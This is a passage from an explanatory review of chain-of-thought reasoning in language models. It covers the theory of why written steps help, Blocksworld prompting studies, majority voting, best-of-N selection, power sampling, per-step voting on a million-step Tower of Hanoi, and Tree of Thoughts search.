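The opening remark sets the order of the moves, which is planning. The list of positions helps with execution, because the model can use it to check whether an action is legal without retracing every earlier move. But a model could record every position correctly and still pick up A too early.

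### Why written steps help

One explanation is that the written steps store intermediate results. Before the last action above, the model needs the position reached after five earlier actions. It can read that position if it has written it down, and otherwise has to reconstruct it. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) applies this explanation to long multiplication. To multiply 3773 by 6821, the model writes the partial products 3,773, 75,460, 3,018,400 and 22,638,000, and then adds them.

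Writing out steps also lets the model do more computation in sequence. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform one after another before producing a token. Once the model has written an intermediate result, it can start from that result when computing the next token.

A third explanation is that writing out the steps replaces an unfamiliar prediction with familiar ones. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, asked models whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year. A model may have been trained on many statements that Nicolas Cage was born in 1964, and it can identify 1964 as even, but text that links a celebrity directly to the word "even" is rare. In one case the model answered "odd" when it responded directly, but got the question right when it wrote the year first.

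In one of three controls that bear on these explanations, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots before answering, as many as there were characters in the equation. The model did about as well as with no reasoning, and Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone does not explain the gain. But a dot is the same whatever the network has calculated, so it cannot carry a result to the next token. The dots add computation in parallel rather than in sequence, so the experiment does not rule out the second explanation.

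In another control, the reasoning came after the answer, and the gain again disappeared, so the examples did more than activate relevant knowledge. In the last control, the model wrote only an equation. This helped on problems with one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where much of the difficulty seems to lie in turning the story into an equation.

### What a transformer cannot work out silently

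In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) considered two tasks: evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used whole numbers modulo a prime, so that each number is a single token, and assumed that the network stores numbers with limited precision. They proved that for any fixed number of layers L and any polynomial Q, there is some problem size n at which no transformer with L layers and width at most Q(n) can always give the answer directly. Making the network wider does not help enough because too little of the calculation can happen in parallel.

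The proof depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which roughly means that circuits of fixed depth cannot solve every problem that circuits of slowly growing depth can. Most theorists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

A small transformer can solve arithmetic problems and equations if it writes out its steps. Feng and colleagues construct one with five layers for arithmetic and one with four for equations, and neither needs more layers or width as the problems get longer. Each token feeds back into the network, so the longest chain of dependent operations, which they call the network's "effective depth", grows with the length of the text. They prove a similar result for dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones in order and reusing the answers.

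*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much expressive power a transformer gains from intermediate reasoning steps depends on the number of steps.

- With about log n steps, a transformer gains little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where so few would help.
- With about n steps, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol.
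- With a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

One example close to planning is deciding whether a directed graph has a route from one node to another. A transformer probably can't do this if it answers immediately or writes only log n steps first, where n is the number of input tokens. About n² steps are enough. For an input of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, log n is about 10 and n² is a million.

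A model can reason in steps without writing them as words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes networks that run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. With as many repetitions as a written chain has steps, these networks can carry out every deterministic computation that the chain can.

These theorems are about what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, and a real model may not have learned that setting. They also concern problems that grow without limit, so they do not rule out a large network solving a six-step Blocksworld problem without writing out the steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealised form of attention. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on their tasks. Accuracy was mostly below 60% when the models had to answer directly, but with enough step-by-step demonstrations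 in training, they learned complete solutions and extended them to longer inputs. Because this improvement came from training, it does not show that a prompt could have had the same effect.

### Revealing a solution and creating one

For planning, the theory implies that a model may succeed by writing out steps even if its network held no solution when it began to write. On this account, the weights contain a method, or at least the ability to take each step, and the model works out the solution by applying it. The phrase "let's think step by step" may elicit the method, but the added computation creates the plan. The matrix multiplications described earlier fit this account because models could do them only in writing.

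*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates the chance of success from each point in a chain of thought to see when the reasoning decides the outcome. It calls a step consequential if it durably changes that chance by at least 0.1. With Qwen3 models answering in their non-thinking mode, consequential steps were less common on GSM8K and another well-known mathematics set than on AIME, a competition for strong school students. Almost all the AIME solutions had at least one, so success on hard problems was usually not settled when the model started. The easier problems are more ambiguous, because a model's chance can stay near 1 whether it already has the answer or will reliably write the steps it needs.

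### Reasoning paths in base models

The best evidence that chain of thought reveals an existing ability comes from an experiment with no reasoning prompt. Wang and Zhou worked mainly with base models, which have learned only to predict text. They gave each model a question in a plain question-and-answer format and took the ten most probable first tokens. They then continued from each with greedy decoding, the usual method of taking the most probable token every time. This produced ten answers instead of one.

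One question was how much 16 glasses cost if the price is $5 each but every second glass costs 60% of that. Greedy decoding gave $60. When the model started instead with the tenth-ranked first token, "We", it calculated the full price, subtracted the discount and reached the correct answer, $64.

To choose among the ten, Wang and Zhou measured how strongly the model preferred its final answer to the alternatives:

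Δ = average over the answer's tokens of (p₁ − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at that position. Δ was 0.029 for the greedy answer of $60 and 0.994 for $64. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the path with the highest Δ contained step-by-step reasoning.

On the full GSM8K, choosing by Δ raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of an instruction-tuned version, and Mistral-7B's from 9.9% to 25.1%. Taking the most common answer from ten ordinary samples reached only 40.6% for PaLM-2 Large and 12.9% for Mistral-7B, because most samples still began with a direct answer. On the question about birth years, choosing by Δ raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 57% to 95%.

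The model was not told how to solve the problems, and the selection used only its own probabilities. But the procedure used ten times as much computation, and the chosen answers usually contained more steps. It therefore showed that the model could reason in writing, but not that it already held the answers.

The effect was weaker on less familiar problems. With two coin flips, accuracy rose from 70% to 94%, but with four it rose only from 48% to 55%, barely above guessing. Wang and Zhou found correct paths among the top ten when a solution took one or two steps, and far fewer when it took three or more. The models made mistakes tracking the coin, or did arithmetic from left to right regardless of the order of operations. Wang and Zhou say that worked examples play a "teaching" role on such tasks. This limits what we can conclude about planning from the experiment, because planning problems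 usually take more than two steps to solve.

### Blocksworld prompts and taller stacks

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether worked examples can teach a language model a planning procedure. They compared several prompts on 261 very easy Blocksworld problems. In each problem, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order.

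| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Example with the position before and after each action | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Examples of a general method: unstack everything, then rebuild | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Examples of building one stack from the table | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

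The phrase that had worked well on school mathematics barely improved accuracy. An example that recorded every position barely helped either, although such bookkeeping should help with execution. Accuracy rose substantially only when the examples demonstrated a strategy, which meant that a person had supplied the plan and the model had to adapt it.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the most specific prompt comes near the largest gain, but this understates their results for the general method. It came within eight points of the specific prompt for GPT-4 and did better for Claude 3 Opus.

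Stechly and colleagues' results on larger problems are more damaging. The examples in the prompts had stacks of two or three blocks, while the tests had stacks of up to 20. Accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew, whichever prompt the models were given. The procedure is the same at any height, so they infer that the models matched patterns in the examples without learning an algorithm.

Small errors that accumulate might also explain the decline. Stechly and colleagues tried to rule this out with nested arithmetic in which every operation involves single digits. All five models they tested got all 118 such operations right but still failed on long expressions, which they attribute to a failure to learn the procedure. But a model that adds correctly in isolation may not do so in the middle of a long text, as happened with Sinha and colleagues' running totals. The model also has to copy a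 long expression accurately from line to line.

Another of their tests, which used examples with wrong reasoning, is more convincing. Accuracy on coin flips was 96.8%, against 98.9% with correct reasoning. On the task of giving the last letter of each word, it was 48.2%, against 51.1%. The models cannot have learned the method from those examples. The examples probably elicited steps that the models could already produce.

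*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) points out that a single chain of thought also encourages the model to follow one line of reasoning, while many planning problems require exploring several and backtracking when one fails.

### Which tasks benefit

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompts and direct answers from 110 papers. Written reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Even that small difference overstates the benefit of reasoning, because direct answers used less computation.

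Their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions showed the same pattern. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement from step-by-step reasoning came from items where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

Sprague and colleagues then separated planning from execution. They had models translate a problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program for a mathematics question. The model then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it step by step, and in a third condition an outside program ran the plan. For many models and tasks, the plan alone accounted for only a small part of the gain over a direct answer. Working through the plan step by step added more, and the outside program usually did best. They conclude that chain of thought mainly improves execution, and that it is a poor substitute for a proper solver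 where one exists.

Here, "planning" means extracting the quantities from a question and relating them to one another. This is narrower than planning in Blocksworld, which requires searching for a sequence of moves. Sprague and colleagues say they left long-horizon planning almost entirely out of their experiments.

Written reasoning can also make results worse. Many recent models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, so the same model can be tested with and without it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) did this for 12 models that take images as well as text. Thinking raised average accuracy by 13.9 points on one task and lowered it by 8.9 on another, with a mean gain of 0.9 over all tasks. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on a detailed emotion-recognition task, but it made results worse in 36% to 57%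 of comparisons on simpler judgements of sentiment. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), thinking reduced Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes.

Some of these losses have little to do with reasoning. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) used a spatial test with several levels of difficulty. A reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% on one level. On the hardest level, most open models did much worse with the prompt, largely because the reasoning used up space they needed for an answer in a strict data format. The share of Mistral-7B's answers in a valid format fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

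A chain of thought can also be too long. *The Deterministic Horizon* reviews studies in which accuracy rises and then falls as the chain gets longer. One of these studies attributes the fall to errors that accumulate with each step, and finds that more capable models do best with shorter chains. On questions about other people's beliefs, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more failures. Difficult questions could cause both, but limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, so the extra length was probably part of the cause.

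### Models that reason without being asked

Asking a model to reason step by step matters less if it already does so by default. The strongest open models now do, according to *Exstill* (2026). OpenAI offers a reasoning effort setting that ranges from "none" to "max".

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the old chain-of-thought prompts still help. They tested three models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Mathstral specialises in mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 is a general model with strong reasoning scores, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without a particular emphasis on reasoning.

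| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Best result with examples from GSM8K | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |

The phrase raised the scores of models that already wrote good reasoning by about two points, and Llama's by 14. On one problem, Llama first gave the wrong answer of 16 litres, reached the correct figure of 15 in its working, and then returned to 16. Asking for steps first sometimes prevents a model from committing to an answer before it has worked through the problem.

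Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating the style and format of the examples distracts a model from the problem. Format did affect the scores. After a single example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in GSM8K's own notation, and 86.9% when the experimenters asked the model to state its final answer separately. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found that examples gave Qwen2.5 models no advantage over the phrase, even when stronger models had written the examples. The Qwen2.5 models tended to ignore the examples and follow the instructions.

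None of these models had the long reinforcement training of current reasoning models, which probably gain even less from being asked to think. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that keep reasoning after being told to answer directly, or that discard a correct answer given in the prompt and work it out again. If a model reasons even when asked for a direct answer, comparing its results with and without a request to think understates what written reasoning contributes.

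A poor baseline can also make other inference-time methods look better than they are. Developers still often report a new model's score with worked examples in the prompt. Mathstral scores about 74% on GSM8K with examples, but close to 84% from the question alone. If a more elaborate procedure reached 84%, it would seem to add ten points when it had added almost none.

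## Sampling several answers and choosing one

A model that samples its tokens can answer the same question differently each time, so one chain of thought may succeed where another fails. A wrapper can therefore collect several answers and return one of them. Choosing well is hard when nothing outside the model shows which answers are right.

### Majority voting

The best-known method is self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The wrapper sends the model the same question N times, with enough randomness that the chains of thought differ. It takes the final answer from each chain and returns the most common one. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote over 40 chains raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute the gain to mistakes that differ from chain to chain, so that chains rarely reach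 the same wrong answer.

To win the vote, the correct answer must be the most common one, but it doesn't need more than half the votes. If 30% of chains reach the correct answer and the rest spread evenly over ten wrong ones, at 7% each, the correct answer wins with enough samples. Voting can fail even when pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, is high. If 40% of chains are correct but 50% agree on a single wrong answer, ten samples include at least one correct answer 99% of the time. Taking more samples still makes voting more likely to choose the wrong answer.

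With only two possible answers and 41 samples, an answer the model gives 60% of the time wins about 90% of majority votes, and one it gives 40% of the time wins about 10%. A test usually contains some problems where the model's more frequent answer is right and others where it is wrong. If the model is right 85% of the time on half the problems and 40% of the time on the other half, its overall accuracy is 62.5% with one sample, 64.6% with three and about 55% with 41. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* states that accuracy always rises with more samples, but *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites research in which accuracy rose and fell because the tests mixed easy and hard questions.

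Votes are easy to count when the answer is a number, but harder when it is a plan, since two valid plans may order their steps differently and long plans rarely match exactly.

### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, the wrapper draws N complete answers, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring answer. The score can come from a program that tests the answer, a trained scorer or the model's own probabilities. A test can add information that the model lacks, as the test suite did when it was used to choose among Codex-S's attempts. A later section covers scorers that make mistakes.

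A score based on the model's probabilities depends on how the wrapper handles length. Each extra token multiplies the probability of the whole answer by a number of at most one, so choosing by total probability favours short answers. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens avoids this. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) compared the two methods on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They sampled at low temperature, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. With the base model Qwen2.5-7B, the answer with the highest total probability was right 62.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single low-temperature answer (63.1%). The answer with the highest average log-probability was right 67.2% of the time.

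### What sampling can recover

No selection method can return a correct answer that the model never produced. If each sample is correct with a small probability C, about 0.69/C samples give an even chance of at least one correct answer. A model with a 1% chance of error on each move solves a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi about 3 times in 100,000, so it would need roughly 20,000 samples for an even chance of success.

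The correct solution would still be the most common one, because any particular wrong solution contains at least one unlikely move. This model has learned the procedure but makes random errors, so voting could in principle find the solution, though it would take an enormous amount of computation. The shortcut model described earlier picks one of five paths at random, each with probability 0.2, so voting will not favour the correct path however many samples are drawn, although pass@k is high for large k.

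Voting uses only the model's own answers, so it can succeed consistently only when the model gives the correct answer more often than any other answer. An improvement from voting is therefore better evidence of ability than a high pass@k.

### Shared mistakes

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares the expected accuracy of a vote over 64 samples with that of a single sample. For small models on hard science questions, voting reduced accuracy on most of the problems. Overall accuracy can still rise, because voting lowers accuracy only slightly on problems that the model rarely solved anyway. The paper also tests whether agreement among a few samples, or the model's uncertainty about each token, can predict which problems would benefit from voting, but neither signal could prevent the losses.

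Written reasoning can make agreement between samples less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew almost 75,000 samples from models with their reasoning mode switched on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Where answers could take any form, the models gave 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning on as with it off.

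Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and found that giving more weight to confident answers never reliably beat a plain vote. In some cases, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when reasoning was on. Best-of-N selection that relies on the model's own probabilities may therefore be unreliable too.

In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three Gemini runs scored 77.4 on questions about videos, while a single call scored 78.5. The runs often made the same mistake, such as counting one person twice because that person appeared in two shots.

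Using different models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) polled 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Weaker models probably explain part of the vote's shortfall, but the agreement on wrong options shows that the models' errors were far from independent.

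### Power sampling

Voting needs many samples to find out which answer the model favours. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead try to draw a single response from a distribution that gives more weight to likely responses. If p(x) is the probability of a complete response x, the target is

π(x) = p(x)^α / (the sum of p(y)^α over all responses y)

With α = 1, this is ordinary sampling. Karan and Du mostly use α = 4, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. As α grows, the target distribution concentrates on the most probable response.

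Low-temperature sampling applies the same power to one token at a time, which can give quite different results. Karan and Du use an example of two-token responses made of the letters a and b. The response ab has a probability of 0.40, ba and bb have 0.25 each, and aa has zero. (These add up to 0.90, but only their ratios matter here.) With α = 2, the two methods weight the first letter as follows.

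| First letter | Original probability | Power distribution | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.40² = 0.160 | 0.40² = 0.160 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 | (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.250 |

The power distribution favours a, which leads to the most probable response, ab. Low-temperature sampling favours b because it adds up the probabilities of each token's continuations before squaring the total. After rescaling, the share of ab rises from 44% to 56% under the power distribution but falls to 39% at low temperature.

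Power sampling therefore involves a form of lookahead. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an imaginary model that either plans or guesses when asked for 2 + 2. It plans 40% of the time, and is then right 95% of the time. When it guesses, it is right 55% of the time. Sampling at low temperature with α = 4 reduces the chance of planning to 16.5%, because guessing is the likelier first step. The power distribution raises it to 55%, because the correct planned answer is the most probable complete response. Overall, the model answers correctly 71% of the time originally, 74% at low temperature and 86% under the power distribution. But this lookahead favours likely text, so it favours correct solutions only if the model gives them a high probability.

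Calculating the power distribution exactly would mean adding up every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly rewrites parts of a response:

1. The model adds a block of up to 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The wrapper picks a random position anywhere in the response so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
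3. The wrapper either accepts the new version or keeps the old one.
4. After ten attempts at rewriting, the model starts the next block.

The probability of accepting a new version is

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)])

where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version from the other. The q terms correct for the fact that low-temperature rewriting already favours some versions. If they are equal and α = 4, the wrapper always accepts a more probable version, and accepts one that is half as probable one time in 16. With enough attempts, the process samples from the target distribution, but a long response may need far more than ten attempts per block. Even with ten, Karan and Du estimate that the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as a single answer on MATH500.

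### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with training the same models on mathematics problems using GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested both on MATH500, the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Ji and colleagues added results for selecting the best of 32 answers by the model's own probabilities, taking a vote over 16 answers, and using their own faster version of power sampling. The table gives accuracy in percent.

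| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| One low-temperature sample | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Best of 32 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.2 | 68.4 | 51.2 | 34.3 |
| Vote over 16 | 67.0 | 74.2 | 28.2 | 78.9 | 59.1 | 38.4 |
| Original power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
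| Faster power sampling | 70.8 | 75.6 | 34.9 | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, the original version of power sampling came within four points of GRPO without changing the model's weights. It used no outside judge, so the models must already have given good solutions a fair amount of probability. On HumanEval, it beat GRPO training, which had used only mathematics. A later section covers whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

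Lowering the temperature produced much of the improvement, including 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500. A plain vote over 16 answers then did better than original power sampling and slightly better than GRPO. On GPQA, a gap of three points is about six questions, so small differences between methods mean little.

The largest gains depend on a low baseline. Karan and Du report that power sampling raised Phi-3.5-mini's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 73.2%. This is almost 60 points above the GRPO-trained model, which scored 13.4%, less than before its training. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured 51.8% for ordinary sampling from Phi and 62.8% for the original power sampling method, a gain of 11 points compared with Karan and Du's 52.

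Azizi and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0% on HumanEval with ordinary sampling, whereas Karan and Du report 32.9%. Karan and Du list the same 32.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the two models' GPQA baselines also match. This could be an error in their table, although different prompts or scoring could also explain the gap. Power sampling still raised the score by about 12 points in Azizi and colleagues' tests.

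One advantage of power sampling over GRPO is that repeated answers remain varied. On MATH500, Azizi and colleagues found that 16 power samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B included a correct answer for about 98% of problems, compared with about 90% for GRPO.

### Faster versions

Rewriting a response is slow because each attempt has to finish before the next begins. Ji and colleagues avoid this by estimating in advance how promising each continuation is. They show that the power distribution for the next token equals the low-temperature distribution multiplied by a factor that depends on the possible futures:

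ζ(token) = the sum of p(future | text so far, token)^α over all futures

To estimate this factor, the model tries eight candidates and writes eight sample continuations of each. This reduced the time per MATH500 problem for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. The MATH500 score of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, rose only from 49.2% to 50.2%.

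Azizi and colleagues have the model write 64 responses in parallel and weight each according to how well it matches the power distribution. When a few responses hold most of the weight, the method copies those and drops lower-weighted ones. It took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 10 to 43 times for the original method. It still computes 64 responses, but a graphics processor can do much of that work at once.

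Other versions change where or how the model rewrites. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) skips blocks in which the model is confident about every token and concentrates on places where it is unsure. This was up to 12.6 times faster than the original method and gave the best or joint-best accuracy in five of nine comparisons, though the accuracy figures for the other methods came from earlier papers. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs two rewriting processes, one with a low α that explores freely and one with a high α that favours likely responses, and swaps responses between them.

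### Criticism of power sampling

Talwar and colleagues argue that these methods search for likely responses rather than sample from the power distribution, and that they gain little from the more elaborate theory. When they ran Azizi and colleagues' method with 64 responses, about eight held nearly all the weight within 64 tokens of each reset. By the end, the responses descended from only six different beginnings. Changing α had little effect on how likely the results were.

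They then tried a much simpler procedure, which generates 16 low-temperature responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, this scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Azizi and colleagues' method. On GPQA, it did somewhat worse than that method with all three models tested.

To test the power distribution, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it directly. This gave the best results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. On MATH500, however, it helped Phi-3.5-mini less than the sampling methods did. The Qwen base model began giving very short answers, because short responses tend to have higher total probabilities. The original samplers may avoid this problem because they don't fully match the power distribution they target.

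Power sampling can also work badly with voting. Suppose three chains of thought that lead to the correct answer each have probability 0.2, and one that leads to a wrong answer has probability 0.3. The correct answer then has twice the total probability of the wrong one. With α = 4, the three correct chains have a combined weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 and the wrong one has 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so the wrong answer wins.

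In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this effect in practice. Weighting the votes this way did worse than an equal vote in seven of nine combinations of model and test. In the worst case, the score fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% of a single sample. They reweighted eight ordinary samples instead of drawing new power samples, and reweighting can leave one response with almost all the weight. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this form of weighting than against a vote over new power samples.

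### Voting on every step

Voting on complete answers becomes impractical when the answers are long, because hardly any two samples match. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) voted on one step at a time. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Once a result wins the vote, the wrapper puts the new position into the next prompt. The prompt never includes the long history that lowered accuracy in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. The model's error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew.

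The wrapper keeps sampling until one result is k votes ahead of every other. To calculate how often this gives the correct result, suppose each vote is correct with probability p and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that the correct result wins contains n + k correct votes and n wrong ones, for some n, and has a probability of p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Swapping correct and wrong votes gives a sequence that the wrong result wins, with a probability of p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). The winning sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever n is. So the correct result wins with probability

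p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The chance of completing all the moves is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. The table shows the results for p = 0.99.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong result at one step | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in about 96 million | 99% |

With k = 4, the wrapper needs about k/(2p − 1), or 4.1, votes per move, for a total of about 4.3 million. The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step. But the steps have to be small, because if each call writes m moves and the wrapper votes on them together, the compute needed rises by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1). With p = 0.99 and 1,000 moves per call, this factor is about 23,000.

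Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and a lead of three votes. This was enough because the model made errors on only about one move in 1,000. They chose this model by estimating the total cost in advance, and more advanced reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so the wrapper also discards responses that suggest the model's reasoning has gone wrong. It rejects any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and samples again. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. These long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding suspicious responses reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Some steps were still difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

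People supplied the strategy, the decomposition into single moves, and the rule for what each prompt should contain. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can carry out a million-step procedure when a wrapper keeps each step short and corrects random errors, but it does not test whether the model can find a plan. Shojaee and colleagues had also supplied the Hanoi algorithm, but they asked for the whole solution in one response, and the algorithm did not help. The contrast suggests that response length was a large part of the difficulty.

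Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find a suitable decomposition itself. They got what they call promising results in preliminary tests on multiplying large numbers, where models proposed ways to split a problem in two and voted on the proposals.

Voting on each step fails when the model's most common choice is wrong. If only 40% of votes are correct and the rest all go to the same wrong answer, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes gives the right result 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of six lowers that to 8%. Pushkin and Abbé found such steps in Checkers Jumping. In a task that allows no mistakes, one of them is enough to make the solution fail.

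## Tree and graph search over partial solutions

Voting on every step makes each choice final before the next step, so it cannot recover when the model's most common choice is wrong. A search procedure can keep several partial solutions open, extend the promising ones and return to an earlier one when a later one fails. The possible solutions form a tree with the problem at the root. Each branch adds one step, and each node is the partial solution up to that point.

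### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, introduced the best-known version. Whoever sets up the search has to decide four things.

- A thought is one step of a solution, such as an equation or a word in a crossword. It should be small enough for the model to write several good candidates, but large enough for it to judge whether a candidate helps.
- The wrapper can get candidates by sampling the same prompt several times, or by asking the model to list different next steps in one response. A list avoids duplicates when few steps are possible.
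- The model scores the resulting partial solutions. It can rate each one separately, with a number or a label such as "impossible", or compare several and vote for the best.
- A search algorithm uses the scores. Breadth-first search extends every partial solution it has kept by one step and then keeps the best b of the results. Depth-first search follows the most promising branch until it finishes or its score falls too low, then goes back to the previous node and tries the next branch.

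In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Yao and colleagues made each thought one equation, which replaces two numbers with their result. A puzzle therefore takes three steps. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first level of the tree might include these branches:

| First equation | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
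|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | No |

The model tries a few combinations of the remaining numbers and labels each branch "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The wrapper collects three labels per branch. If the labels are right, the first two branches survive. From 4, 4 and 10, the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, or 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10. Only the first pair can make 24, as 4 × 6, so the full answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

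Scoring already involves some lookahead, since the surest way to tell that 4, 4 and 10 can make 24 is to find the rest of the solution. No combination of 5, 10 and 13 makes 24, but that branch is harder to judge because some combinations come close. The three numbers add up to 28, and 10 × 13 ÷ 5 is 26.

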